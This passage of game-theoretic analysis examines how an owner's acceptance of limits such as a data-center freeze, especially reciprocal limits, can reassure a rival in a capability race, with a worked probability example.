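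A limit can fail one of these tests and still be useful. The rival may learn almost nothing about the owner's intentions from a freeze on data centers, but if the owner would need a year to get around it, the rival may be able to wait. A limit that the rival can't see gives it no reason to wait. A limit that the owner can end in an afternoon gives the rival a reason to wait only if a threatening owner would have refused it.

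A rival can learn more from an owner's acceptance of a strict limit if it offers to accept the same limit itself. Suppose half of harmless owners and half of threatening ones would accept the limit alone. The rival then learns nothing from acceptance, and its estimate of the probability that the owner is threatening stays at 0.30. If the rival's offer raises acceptance to 90% among harmless owners but leaves it at 50% among threatening ones, the estimate for an owner that accepts falls to 0.19, below the 0.25 threshold for an attack. It would stay below that threshold as long as fewer than 70% of threatening owners accepted.

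An owner can test whether a rival wants reassurance, without giving anything up first, by offering a limit that takes effect only if the rival adopts it too. If the rival refuses, it may be too far behind to accept a freeze, and a limit that leaves it room to catch up might work. But if it refuses every version while demanding that the owner stop, it may want to win the race more than it wants to be reassured.
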